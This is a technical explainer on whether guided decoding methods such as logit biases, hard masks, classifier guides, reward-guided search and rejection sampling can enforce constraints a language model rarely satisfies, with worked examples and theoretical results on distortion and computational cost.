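# Can guided decoding enforce constraints that the underlying language model resists?

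## How guided decoding works and what it means for a model to resist

Guided decoding controls what a language model writes without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. It works during generation, either by influencing the choice of each next word or by selecting among finished texts. Developers use it to force output into a format that another program can read, to keep insults or banned words out of a chatbot's answers, and to steer text towards a topic or tone. In *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) divide such control into hard control over content, such as a text's structure, and soft control over attributes, such as sentiment. They also require the controlled text to stay fluent, helpful and varied.

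Both demands are easy to meet when the model already tends to satisfy the constraint. A model that writes JSON (a text format for exchanging data between programs) nearly every time loses almost nothing when a developer makes JSON compulsory. The demands are harder to meet when the model would break the constraint on almost every try. Such a model is said to resist the constraint, a term that describes its probabilities and doesn't imply that it has a will.

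In its broad sense, "guided decoding" covers any method that changes which tokens a model outputs without changing its weights. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for methods that pick the next token with a "guidance function", and puts methods that contrast two models in a separate category.

### From logits to text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

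P(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

Only the gaps between logits affect the tokens' probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely, and a gap of 5 makes it about 148 times as likely.

A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding picks the most likely one. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after removing unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 90%. A temperature setting can sharpen or flatten the distribution beforehand. The system appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text until the model produces an end-of-text token.

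Suppose a developer wants a JSON answer that must start with a curly brace, but the model gives the word "The" a probability of 0.98 and the brace 0.001. "The" is 980 times as likely as the brace, so its logit is higher by the natural logarithm of 980, about 6.9. Any method that works on logits has to make up that difference.

Researchers use two measures of what steering does to the text. KL divergence measures how far the steered distribution has moved from the model's own. It is calculated by drawing outputs from the steered model and averaging the logarithm of how many times likelier steering made each one, so it is zero if nothing has changed. Perplexity measures fluency by how poorly a reference language model predicts the text. A perplexity of 25 means that the reference model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 25 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity indicates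 more fluent text, but not necessarily better text. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) set GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to complete the closing couplets of Shakespeare's sonnets. Its unguided lines had an average perplexity of 44, compared with 334 for Shakespeare's own, but a success rate of zero at metre and rhyme.

### Shifting and masking the logits

The simplest intervention adds a constant to the logits of chosen tokens at every step. OpenAI offers this on some of its models, with a bias from −100 to 100 for each token. A bias of b multiplies a token's odds by e to the power b. The effect on the brace looks like this under plain sampling:

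| Intervention | Probability of the brace |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Bias of 1 | 0.3% |
| Bias of 5 | 13% |
| Bias of 6.9 | 50% |
| Bias of 10 | 96% |
| Mask that forbids only "The" | 5% |
| Mask that permits only the brace | 100% |

Greedy decoding is more abrupt, because its choice of token changes only once the bias exceeds 6.9. The useful range can be narrow in practice too. OpenAI reported in an earlier version of its help page that a bias of 1 on "microwave" often failed to bring the word into a recipe, 5 worked, and 10 made it appear too often.

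Forbidding one token is very different from requiring another, as the two masks in the table show. After "The" is masked, most of the remaining probability is on other tokens that the developer does not want either. OpenAI also warns that even with a bias of −100, a banned word may still appear with different capitalization or as a sequence of smaller tokens.

A fixed bias does not change with context. The bias that produces the opening brace still applies at the tenth token, where a second brace would ruin the format. Fitting the biases to data does not remove the problem. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026), a learned bias shortens answers partly by suppressing the words a model uses to start checking its work, which risks losing useful checks.

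A hard mask avoids this by working out the permitted tokens afresh at each step. For a format such as JSON, a parser keeps track of the text so far and determines which tokens could legally come next. The mask, as *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) defines it, adds 0 to the logit of every permitted token and minus infinity to all the others. Forbidden tokens end up with probability zero, and softmax rescales the rest. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens the feasible mass. The rule is then

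masked probability = model's probability / feasible mass

for permitted tokens, and zero for the others. The KL divergence at that step equals log(1 / feasible mass). If the model already gives permitted tokens 0.9, the mask moves the distribution by about 0.1. If the brace is the only permitted token, the feasible mass is 0.001 and the distance is about 6.9.

A mask rescales the probabilities of the permitted tokens. If all of those probabilities are zero, no token can follow, as Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constrained Decoding*. Softmax in principle never gives an exact zero, but trimming does. If "The" has at least 90% of the probability, a top-p cut-off of 90% keeps only "The". A mask applied afterwards that forbids "The" then leaves no token to choose.

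When the mask works, its guarantee is absolute, but it covers only "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers" (*Decode-Time Grammars*, 2026). It does not ensure that the output ends or that its content is right.

### Scoring the next token with a second model

Masks suit rules that a program can check as the text grows. A poet who never picks a word that breaks the metre will never break the metre. Formality and topic allow no such test, because no single word makes a letter formal. Yang and Klein's method, FUDGE, therefore trains a small classifier to read an unfinished text and predict whether the finished one will have the attribute. The training data consist of complete texts with known labels, cut off at every possible point. At each step FUDGE computes

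P(next token, given the attribute) ∝ P(next token) × P(finished text has the attribute, given the text so far plus that token)

and rescales the products so that they sum to 1. Say the model gives "want" a probability of 0.30 and "prefer" 0.05, and the classifier puts the chance of a formal sentence at 0.1 after "want" and 0.8 after "prefer". The products are 0.03 and 0.04, and "prefer" moves ahead.

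A classifier used this way is called a guide, as is any reward model or small language model whose scores steer the output. With a perfect guide, FUDGE would achieve exact conditioning, meaning it would produce valid texts in the same proportions as the model itself does. *Attention Meets Reachability* notes that exact conditioning requires weighting each candidate token by the chance that the text eventually meets the constraint if that token is chosen. A hard mask registers only whether meeting the constraint is still possible. Real guides are imperfect, and Yang and Klein concede that FUDGE cannot fully guarantee the desired attribute. Its classifier is an approximation, and to save time it scores only the model's 200 most likely next tokens.

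Approximation errors matter more when the model resists. A FUDGE classifier that assigns a success probability of 1 after the brace and 0.01 after "The" would be good by most standards. Yet the products are 0.001 for the brace and 0.0098 for "The", so "The" still leads by almost 10 to 1. To reverse the order, the classifier would have to assign "The" a success probability of about 0.001 or lower, and few classifiers are reliable at probabilities that low.

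One answer is to exaggerate the guide's probabilities. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), an early form of the idea, runs a small language model twice at each step, once with a label for the wanted attribute and once with a label for its opposite. It uses Bayes' rule to turn the two sets of predictions into an attribute probability for every token in the vocabulary at once. It then raises that probability to a power greater than 1 before multiplying it by the base model's probability for the token. With a power of 2, the classifier in the JSON example would put the brace ahead of "The" by about 10 to 1. However, the result no longer follows from the rules of probability, which is why Yang and Klein chose not to strengthen FUDGE this way.

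*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) describes a still earlier method, PPLM, which changes the model's stored representation of the text so far. Before the model computes its next logits, PPLM makes several small changes, usually three to ten, each calculated to raise the classifier's score. These changes alone soon lead to unnatural text that the classifier wrongly scores highly, so PPLM adds a KL divergence penalty to keep the output close to the unmodified model's.

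DExperts needs no classifier. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, take two language models, which can be much smaller than the underlying model. They train one further on text with the wanted attribute (the expert) and the other on text with the unwanted one (the anti-expert). The steered logits are

model's logits + α × (expert's logits − anti-expert's logits)

where α sets the strength. Equivalently, the method multiplies each token's probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power α. Where the pair agree, the difference is zero and the underlying model decides alone. Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". An anti-expert that has learned from toxic comments gives "her" more weight than "his", and subtracting its logits lowers "her".

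Liu and colleagues set α to 2 against toxic language. At that strength, an expert pair would have to favour the brace over "The" by a factor of about 31 to close the gap of 6.9. That may be achievable, but DExperts would already have removed the brace. To keep the text fluent, it trims the underlying model's distribution before adding the experts' scores, and no value of α can restore a trimmed token. With a top-p setting of 90%, as in the paper, only "The" would again remain. FUDGE's limit of 200 tokens would keep the brace, because the tokens other than "The" and the brace have a combined probability of only 0.019, so at most 18 of them can be likelier than the brace.

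Guided decoding steers every token, including the one that ends the text. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) reports that a guide from a different model family suppresses this end token in anywhere from 0% to 99% of cases, and that the text the model writes afterwards can obscure correct answers.

The guide can also be a reward model, which gives a text a single score and is usually trained on pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred. In *ARGS*, Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) take the k most likely tokens at each step, append each one separately to the text so far, and have the reward model score the k results. They add w times the reward to the language model's own score for each token and keep the token with the highest total. The reward model therefore runs k times for every token written. They settled on k = 10 and w = 1.5 for a model with seven billion parameters.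 Raising w increased the average reward up to a point, after which both the reward and the coherence of the text declined.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give the general form of such rules:

score = log-probability of the token + w × reward

Sampling from these scores multiplies each token's probability by exp(w × reward). This is a heuristic. Ideally, the weight would depend on the reward of the finished text, suitably averaged over every possible continuation. That average cannot be computed, so the method uses the reward of the unfinished text instead.

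### Choosing among finished texts

Checking the text only after it is complete avoids that difficulty. In rejection sampling, a program draws a whole output from the model, checks it, and draws again if it fails. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) treats the constraint as a function that returns yes or no for any finished text. The constraint probability, p, is the chance that a complete draft from the unsteered model passes. Rejection sampling never releases an invalid text, and it achieves exact conditioning without any formula for the individual steps. However, it can be slow, because at p = 0.001 it takes a thousand drafts on average to get one that passes.

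In best-of-N, the model writes a preset number of complete drafts, N, and the program keeps the one the guide scores highest. This suits qualities that come in degrees, such as helpfulness, and it was the most effective of the methods without retraining that Chittepu and colleagues tested. It works less well when the model resists the constraint, because few, if any, drafts are likely to be valid. If each draft has a probability p = 0.001 of being valid, the chance of getting at least one valid draft out of 16 is 1.6%.

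### Four sources of resistance

A small p can have several causes, and the cause decides which remedies have a chance.

Valid outputs may be rare even when no single step looks like an obstacle. Suppose a constraint bars one common token, and the model gives that token a 2% chance at each of 200 steps. The feasible mass is 0.98 at every step, yet fewer than 2 outputs in 100 are valid. A mask handles that case well. It does worse with a couplet, where almost any word is acceptable until the line has to end on the rhyme, and by then the earlier words may have left no good way to reach it. Kim and colleagues study a similar constraint, in which a story with a gloomy opening has to end happily. Because the rarity is a property of the whole text, only a method that looks ahead or judges finished texts can detect it.

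In other cases the model gives permitted tokens almost no probability at a few steps, as with the brace. Reddy and colleagues followed one example token by token, in which the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x and put the answer in a JSON template with a single slot. The feasible mass stayed below 0.53 throughout and was near zero for the early tokens. The mask forced the model to produce them anyway, and the output was valid JSON with the wrong answer, 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, one step short of the solution. When the model first wrote a free draft and then filled in the template with that draft in view, it gave the correct answer, 14.

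Forcing a token therefore doesn't ensure that the model gets the task right. A mask can force tokens that a developer can specify beforehand, such as a brace. The model still has to supply the number in the slot, and it must do so after an opening it would almost never have written, without room to work out the answer. In the example, it spread its probability over several numbers, with 0.46 on a wrong one.

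Nguyen and colleagues, however, prove that masking cannot lower the probability of the correct answer when the prompt and any prior reasoning are held fixed and the constraint permits that answer. Masking divides this probability by the feasible mass at each step along the answer's path, and none of these masses exceeds 1. The proof is sound, but it guarantees little where resistance is strong, because it concerns the probability of a correct answer in the required format. For a model that almost never uses the format, that probability is close to zero to begin with. The result also does not cover constraints on the reasoning itself, which Nguyen and colleagues say can help or hurt.

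A model can also follow a constraint where it is enforced and return to its preferred output later. Every token depends on all the text before it, so a forced opening has some lasting influence, but so do the prompt and the model's training. A mask that blocks "I cannot" only at the start of a reply does not prevent a refusal three sentences later. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025), models received between 20% and 80% of a stronger model's reasoning and had to continue from there. With the larger shares, most did at least as well when made to answer immediately as when they continued reasoning. Some did worse when they continued, because they overrode correct information they had already received.

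Those failures may be due to drift, or the models may have been unable to follow the argument. Lack of ability is the only source of resistance that choosing among the model's own outputs cannot overcome. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) observes that methods that sample and select are limited by the quality of the candidates the underlying model can produce. A mask can make a weak model write valid JSON, but it doesn't make the model better at algebra.

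A model that rarely produces a certain kind of output may still be able to produce it. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), a stronger reasoning model replaced about 4% of a weaker model's tokens, at the points where the two disagreed most. The result matched or beat a reasoning model of the weaker one's size. Replacing 25% of the tokens at random positions helped less, so the gain did not come merely from mixing in a better model's tokens. With a different pair of models, replacing about 20% of the tokens closed 91% of the performance gap. The weaker model wrote all the other tokens, so it must already have had much of the ability. But the corrections came from a model that could do the task itself, and a classifier that only detects whether a text is polite or well formed cannot supply them.

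## Mathematical results: the cost of enforcing an unlikely constraint exactly

This section assumes that a program can tell without error whether a finished text satisfies the constraint. Real guides make mistakes, which cause other problems. Even with a perfect check, enforcing an unlikely constraint changes the model's output in a way that no method can avoid. It also takes computation, and the amount depends heavily on the constraint.

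### The smallest possible change

Exact conditioning discards every invalid output and scales up the valid ones by a common factor:

exact probability of a valid output = model's probability of it / p

In one test by Kim and colleagues, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, writes 30 tokens without a prompt, and the text must contain the string "amazing". Without this constraint, about 0.23% of its texts contain the string, so p is 0.0023. Exact conditioning therefore makes each of those texts about 435 times as likely.

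The KL divergence follows directly. Every text that can still appear has become 1/p times as likely, so the logarithm of that ratio is the same for all of them, and so is the average:

KL divergence = log(1/p) = −log p

For "amazing" this comes to 6.1. Kim and colleagues also prove that no sampler that always obeys the constraint can stay closer to the model. For any such sampler,

KL from the model = log(1/p) + KL from exact conditioning

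and a KL divergence is never negative. A program that printed one approved sentence every time would obey the constraint too. But if the model gave that sentence a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the distance would be 46.

These distances measure how much the distribution has changed, not how much worse the texts are. A reader who sees only texts containing "amazing" may find nothing wrong with any of them.

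### One success in 1/p drafts

Rejection sampling conditions exactly on the constraint but needs 1/p drafts on average, where p is the probability that a draft satisfies the constraint. Some runs take much longer, because the chance that n drafts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% only after about 3/p drafts.

| Constraint probability p | KL divergence | Average drafts | Drafts for a 95% chance of one success |
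|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 20 | 59 |
| 0.005 | 5.3 | 200 | about 600 |
| 0.0023 | 6.1 | 435 | about 1,300 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 1 million | 3 million |

The row for 0.005 corresponds to Kim and colleagues' example of a gloomy story that has to end happily. The distance grows slowly as p falls, but the number of drafts grows exponentially with the distance.

Reweighting the drafts doesn't avoid this problem. Importance sampling draws from one distribution, the source, and weights the draws to learn about another, the target. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show that in a fairly general setting this takes about exp(KL) draws, and that far fewer are not enough. When the source is the plain model and the target is the model conditioned exactly on the constraint, exp(KL) is again 1/p.

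Drafts from a better source do help. A deployer could prompt the model to use the word "amazing", or train a copy to favour it, and then apply rejection sampling to the new drafts. The released texts would all be valid, but they would follow the new source's proportions instead of the original model's. Kim and colleagues prove an exact relation between the two effects. If d is the KL divergence of exact conditioning from the new source, then

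d = log(average number of drafts) + KL of exact conditioning from the released texts

Neither term can be negative, so both are small when d is small. With d = 1, rejection sampling needs at most 2.7 drafts on average. Such a source is difficult to find, and Kim and colleagues' experiments mostly concern training one.

### What masking does to whole texts

A hard mask needs only one draft. For a valid output, dividing by the feasible mass at every step gives

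masked probability of the output = model's probability of it / product of the feasible masses along its path

This is where masking departs from exact conditioning, which divides every valid output by the same number, p. Masking divides each output by a number that depends on the path taken. Taking the logarithm of the change and averaging over the texts that the masked model writes, Reddy and colleagues obtain the cumulative distortion, which they call a "projection tax":

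KL divergence = average of the sum, over all steps, of log(1 / feasible mass)

If the barred token has a 2% chance at each of 200 steps, masking it causes a distortion of only 0.02 per step but 4.0 over the whole text. This is the smallest distortion possible, since log(1/p) is also 4.0. The mask achieves exact conditioning here because the product of the allowed probabilities is the same on every path.

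The example depends on the banned token being equally likely in every context, which is not true of words in real texts. Kim and colleagues consider a ban on the word "malaria". Exact conditioning would make a phrase such as "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" rarer, because the model so often continues it with "malaria". A mask leaves the phrase as common as it was and only blocks the banned word after it, so the sentence has to name some other risk.

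Requiring a word causes the opposite problem. A mask can prevent the model from stopping until it has written "trophy", so any text that ends will contain the word. But most texts in which the model would naturally mention a trophy start differently from its other texts, and the mask doesn't make those openings more likely. Kim and colleagues expect the texts to run too long as a result, but they did not test this.

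The distortion can also be slight. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes random bits under the constraint that at least one bit is 0. With three bits, seven strings are valid, and exact conditioning gives each a probability of 1/7. Masking gives 110 a probability of 1/4 and the others 1/8 each, because a model that has written 11 must write 0 next.

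### The look-ahead rule

To achieve exact conditioning one token at a time, a program can use FUDGE's formula with the true chance of a valid ending in place of a classifier's estimate:

P(next token, given a valid ending) = P(next token) × (chance of a valid ending after that token) / (chance of a valid ending before it)

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) study constraints written as grammars and call the chance of a valid ending the "expected future grammaticality". In their account, a mask crudely approximates the rule by replacing every chance above zero with 1.

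The replacement can go badly wrong. Suppose a reply can begin with token A or token B. The model gives A a higher probability, but almost none of the continuations it would generate after A are valid.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a valid ending afterwards | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.0009 | 0.09 |
| Probability under exact conditioning | 1% | 99% |
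| Probability under masking | 90% | 10% |

Tokens A and B can both lead to a valid text, so the mask permits both, and the model still prefers A. After A, the mask has to force a continuation that the model would produce once in a thousand tries. The resulting text is valid, but a reader can't tell from its form that 99% of the valid texts the model generates without the mask begin with B.

The constraint isn't especially unlikely. The two products add up to p = 0.0909, so rejection sampling needs only 11 drafts on average. If the token right after A or B determines whether the text is valid, exact conditioning distorts the model by log(11), or 2.4, and masking distorts it by 6.2. According to the formula for whole texts, the difference arises because exact conditioning makes every valid text 11 times as likely, while masking makes those that begin with A 1,000 times as likely and those that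 begin with B only 1.1 times as likely. Reddy and colleagues describe this as a pull towards prefixes that are easy locally. A is as easy as possible at the first step because the mask removes nothing there, and all the difficulty comes later.

Park and colleagues produced such a trap with a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of binary digits ending in 1, which it writes correctly about 90% of the time. Then they imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. The model was about equally likely to start with either digit. Whenever it started with 0, the mask forced it to finish 00000, which breaks the prompt's instruction. Only 30% of the masked outputs ended in 1.

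The error that masking introduces at a single step depends on how much the permitted tokens differ in their chances of leading to a valid ending. *Attention Meets Reachability* proves that masking agrees with exact conditioning at a given step if and only if every permitted token has the same chance. Otherwise, the KL divergence between the two at that step is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest chance to the smallest. In the trap, this limit is log(900), or 6.8, and the actual divergence is 3.8. Masking can therefore work well even for a very unlikely constraint, provided that the permitted tokens at each step have similar chances of leading to a valid ending.

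### Masks that never finish

A mask may also fail to produce a valid text, because it ensures only that a valid ending exists, and the model may hit the token limit before reaching it. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, describe a model that keeps opening new braces in a JSON object. Each brace is legal because enough closing braces could still follow, but the model reaches the limit before closing them, which leaves the object invalid. In their tests, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had 128 tokens to write a function call in JSON. With ordinary masking, about 95% of the outputs were valid, even when the system developed 16 candidate texts in parallel.

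Their remedy is a mask that takes the token limit into account. It works for any constraint that can be checked by a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads each token. The program works backwards from the limit to find which states can still reach an accepting state in the number of tokens left, and it forbids any token that leads to a different state. With this mask, all the outputs in the test were valid, and generation took 10% longer than without constraints, compared with 8% for the ordinary mask. But the improved mask still only allows or forbids each token, so it can fall into the same kind of trap.

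### Why the look-ahead is hard to compute

The look-ahead rule would solve all of these problems if a program could compute the chance of a valid ending. In principle, that means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) points out that such a sum is needed even to find the chance that a text of fixed length ends in "love". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations.

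Exact enforcement takes less computation for models that predict each word from only the last few words, such as n-gram models. A program can group all texts that end in the same few words and handle them at once. This grouping doesn't work for modern language models, because their predictions can depend on everything written so far.

Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that another general shortcut is unlikely, even when the only constraint is that the text be exactly L tokens long. Computing the probability of meeting that constraint is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula, the assignments of true and false that make it true. The proof takes a formula with m variables and builds an artificial model from it. The model writes m random bits, one for each variable. If those values make the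 formula true, it ends the text immediately, and if not, it writes one more symbol first. Each next-token probability is easy to compute, but the chance that the text is exactly m + 1 tokens long, counting the end token, is the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ. A fast way to compute that chance would therefore let us count solutions quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

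The difficulty in this proof comes entirely from the model, since checking a text's length is easy. Pachet and Roy conclude that practical systems for writing to a fixed length or metre produce biased samples, often without anyone knowing which valid texts they miss. Rejection sampling is an exception. It never computes the chance of a valid ending and remains exact, but it needs an average of 1/p drafts. Estimating the chance by trial involves much the same work, because in the trap it would take about 1,000 continuations of A to see one that is valid.

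### No left-to-right model can match the target in general

Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, another model trained for the purpose cannot, in general, produce exactly the right distribution by writing from left to right. P ≠ NP is the standard conjecture that some puzzles whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve.

A whole text can be easy to produce even when its next token is hard to predict. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives the example of documents that state a large number followed by its two prime factors. A program can produce them easily by choosing the primes first and multiplying. A model that writes from left to right has to state the number first and then find its factors, which nobody knows how to do quickly for large numbers.

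Kim and colleagues' proof uses a logic puzzle called 3SAT. The underlying model writes a puzzle, a separator and a proposed solution, which may be wrong. One such text might be

(x1 or not x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x3) # 1 1 0

The constraint requires the solution to be correct. This one is correct because setting x1 and x2 to true and x3 to false makes both brackets true. The solution 0 1 0 would make the first bracket false. Checking a solution takes very little time, even for long puzzles.

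Suppose another left-to-right model matched exact conditioning and could compute each next token reasonably fast. It would write only puzzles that have a solution, because valid texts contain only solvable puzzles. One could then test whether a given puzzle has a solution by feeding it to the model piece by piece and checking whether the model gives it a probability above zero. This test would be fast, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

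The theorem covers trained models as well as steered ones, so fine-tuning doesn't get around it in general. It also limits masking, because a mask that guaranteed a valid ending would have to forbid the separator after any puzzle without a solution, and this would require determining which puzzles have one. But the theorem concerns exact agreement and doesn't establish how close an approximation can get. Kim and colleagues go on to train approximations and filter their output.

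### When even one valid output is hard to find

Many deployers need only one valid text, not texts in the right proportions. Botta and colleagues study this easier task, in which the output only has to satisfy the constraint and have some probability under the model. They show that it can be intractable for two different reasons.

One reason exact enforcement can be hard is lack of information about the model. In the paper's first theorem, the output is a string of D bits that must contain an even number of 1s. The model generates the first D − 1 bits at random, then sets the last bit to make the number of 1s odd, unless the first D − 1 bits match one secret string, in which case it makes the number even. The only valid output the model can produce is therefore the secret string followed by its final bit. Querying the model on any other string reveals only that the string is not the secret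 one, so every method that learns about the model by querying it needs on the order of 2^(D − 1) queries. For a 31-bit output, that is about a billion.

Here p is 1/2^(D − 1), so the number of queries is about 1/p. No method that treats the model as a black box can do substantially better than rejection sampling on every problem. Anyone could write down an even string, such as all zeros, but the model would almost certainly never produce it. Botta and colleagues present the theorem as a case for checking unfinished texts, but such a check would be useless in this example because every unfinished string can still become even. The missing information is about the model.

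The other reason is that finding any string that satisfies the constraint may be hard. The second theorem shows that this can happen even when the model gives every string of bits some probability, as a series of coin flips would. The constraint supplies a list of numbers and a target, and each bit determines whether to include one of the numbers in a sum that must equal the target. With the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13 and a target of 16, the valid strings are 1001 and 1110. Checking a string only requires adding up the chosen numbers, but finding a valid one is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method for it would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

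In this case, checking unfinished strings would help a great deal. A program that could tell whether an unfinished string can still reach the target could test both values of each bit and keep one that passes. Botta and colleagues calculate the benefit in a simple case where the model writes random bits and only the string of all zeros is valid. For a string of D bits, rejection sampling needs D × 2ᴰ calls to the model on average, while checking each bit as it appears needs 2D. For 20 bits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40. For the knapsack problem, though, the program would have to solve the puzzle to check an unfinished string.

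### What the worst cases leave open

All of these proofs rely on a model or constraint built to be difficult. They rule out a method that works for every model and constraint, but they don't show that JSON, a word ban or a polite tone is hard to enforce on the models people use. No one has proved that these are easy to enforce, either. Kim and colleagues know of no left-to-right method that conditions exactly on even one banned word, and they doubt that one exists.

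Some constraints are easy to enforce exactly even when p is tiny. Suppose the output only has to start with a brace, which the model writes with probability 0.001. Rejection sampling discards nearly a thousand drafts on average before it accepts one. Writing the brace and letting the model continue gives exactly the same distribution in a single draft. Both Kim and colleagues and Pachet and Roy note that the same holds for any fixed opening. So p determines how far the output distribution must move from the model's own, but not how much computation the move requires.

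Other methods compute the look-ahead for a simpler model. Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model, which has a limited memory, to imitate the language model. They can calculate the hidden Markov model's chance of a valid ending exactly, and they use the result to guide the language model. This method takes three to ten times as long per token as unconstrained generation, and its accuracy depends on how good the imitation is.

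Diffusion language models fill in many positions of a text together over several rounds, and within each round they predict each token independently of the others. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) proves that this independence makes exact conditioning feasible for any constraint that a finite automaton can check. The algorithm first samples the automaton's state at the middle of the text, then the states at the middle of each half, and so on down to single tokens. The guarantee applies to the predictions made in one round. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* observes that independent predictions do not make a good language model on their own.

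Rejection sampling can also waste fewer drafts and remain exact. In *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) start with ordinary rejection sampling, which accepts fewer than 1% of drafts in many structured domains. Their program goes through each draft token by token, records every next token that would have made the text invalid, and removes the probability of those invalid continuations from later drafts. They prove that the samples still follow the model's exact conditional distribution and that the acceptance rate never falls.

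In the trap with tokens A and B, this works almost at once. A first draft that begins with A will nearly always fail, and the program then removes all the invalid continuations of A, which have a combined probability of 0.899. The chance that the next draft is valid rises from 9% to 90%. But this again assumes that the token after A determines whether the text is valid. If a text becomes invalid only at its end, as a gloomy story does, a failed draft rules out little beyond itself, and the number of drafts needed stays close to 1/p. Parys and colleagues accept that their method could still need many drafts for constraints designed to defeat it, but argue that most constraints in practical use, such as programming-language grammars, allow a program to detect errors early.

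## Mathematical results: what happens when the guide makes mistakes

If the guide gave the exact chance of a valid ending after every candidate token, token-by-token steering would be exact. The look-ahead rule multiplies each token's probability by the chance of a valid ending after that token, divided by the chance before it. The chance after one token is also the chance before the next, so over a whole text everything cancels except the final chance, which is 1 for a valid text, and the initial chance, p. Every valid text therefore becomes 1/p times as likely, as exact conditioning requires.

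A perfect guide would save a great deal of computation. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that the change at each step can be small even when the total change is huge. A guide that at most doubles each token's probability can still make a 50-token text 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times as likely. Rejection sampling might need that many drafts to do what a perfect guide does in one.

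In general, though, no fast method can compute these chances, even with a perfect checker for finished texts. Developers instead train a FUDGE-style guide to estimate them from texts the model has written, usually by minimising the squared difference between the guide's score and the outcome. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the scores would converge to the true chances, but in practice some error always remains.

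Even perfect scores only work if the program samples in proportion to them. Suppose a model writes 20 random bits. The reward is 1 if the first bit and the last ten are all 0, about 0.002 if the first bit is 1, and 0 otherwise. A perfect score for an unfinished text is the average reward over its possible endings, which is about 0.001 after a first 0 and 0.002 after a first 1. A program that always picks the higher-scoring bit therefore starts with 1 and earns only about 0.002. Keeping the 512 highest-scoring unfinished texts at each step doesn't help. Sampling in proportion to the same scores earns the full reward a third of the time.

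### Small errors over a long text

In an example by Rohatgi and colleagues, a model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and the constraint forbids c. Exact conditioning then chooses each letter by a fair coin toss between a and b. If the guide's score is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a, and is otherwise correct, the steered model writes a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%.

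That hardly matters in a short text. Among 100 letters there will be about 52 a's instead of 50, well within the random variation of about 5. Among 10,000 letters there will be about 5,238 instead of 5,000, an excess far larger than the random variation of about 50. The table shows the total variation distance from exact conditioning, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

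| Length in letters | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 |

With an error of ε per step, the distance grows in proportion to ε times the square root of the length, until it approaches 1. A text 100 times as long therefore needs a guide with one tenth the error per step to keep the distance the same. In this example every output still obeys the constraint, because the guide always gives c a score of zero. That is enough for a deployer who only needs valid text, but the mix of valid texts is very different from the model's natural mix.

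The errors build up because the guide's scores are inconsistent from one letter to the next. Its score is 10% too high after a and correct after b, but the average score one letter later is 5% too high in both cases. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors do not grow with length if each score equals the average of the scores one token later, weighted by the model's probabilities. Some guides have this property by design, and Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this is why such guides have worked better in practice than networks trained to output a score directly, although they may be harder to train.

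### Guides that react too late

A delay in the guide's scores can be worse than a small bias. Suppose a model writes random bits and the goal is to favour 1s, so that exact steering would write a 1 with probability 73%. The guide gives each text the score that was correct one token earlier, which is always within a factor of two of the correct score. Both options for the next bit then get the same score, because the text before them is the same, so the guide has no effect and the model writes a 1 half the time.

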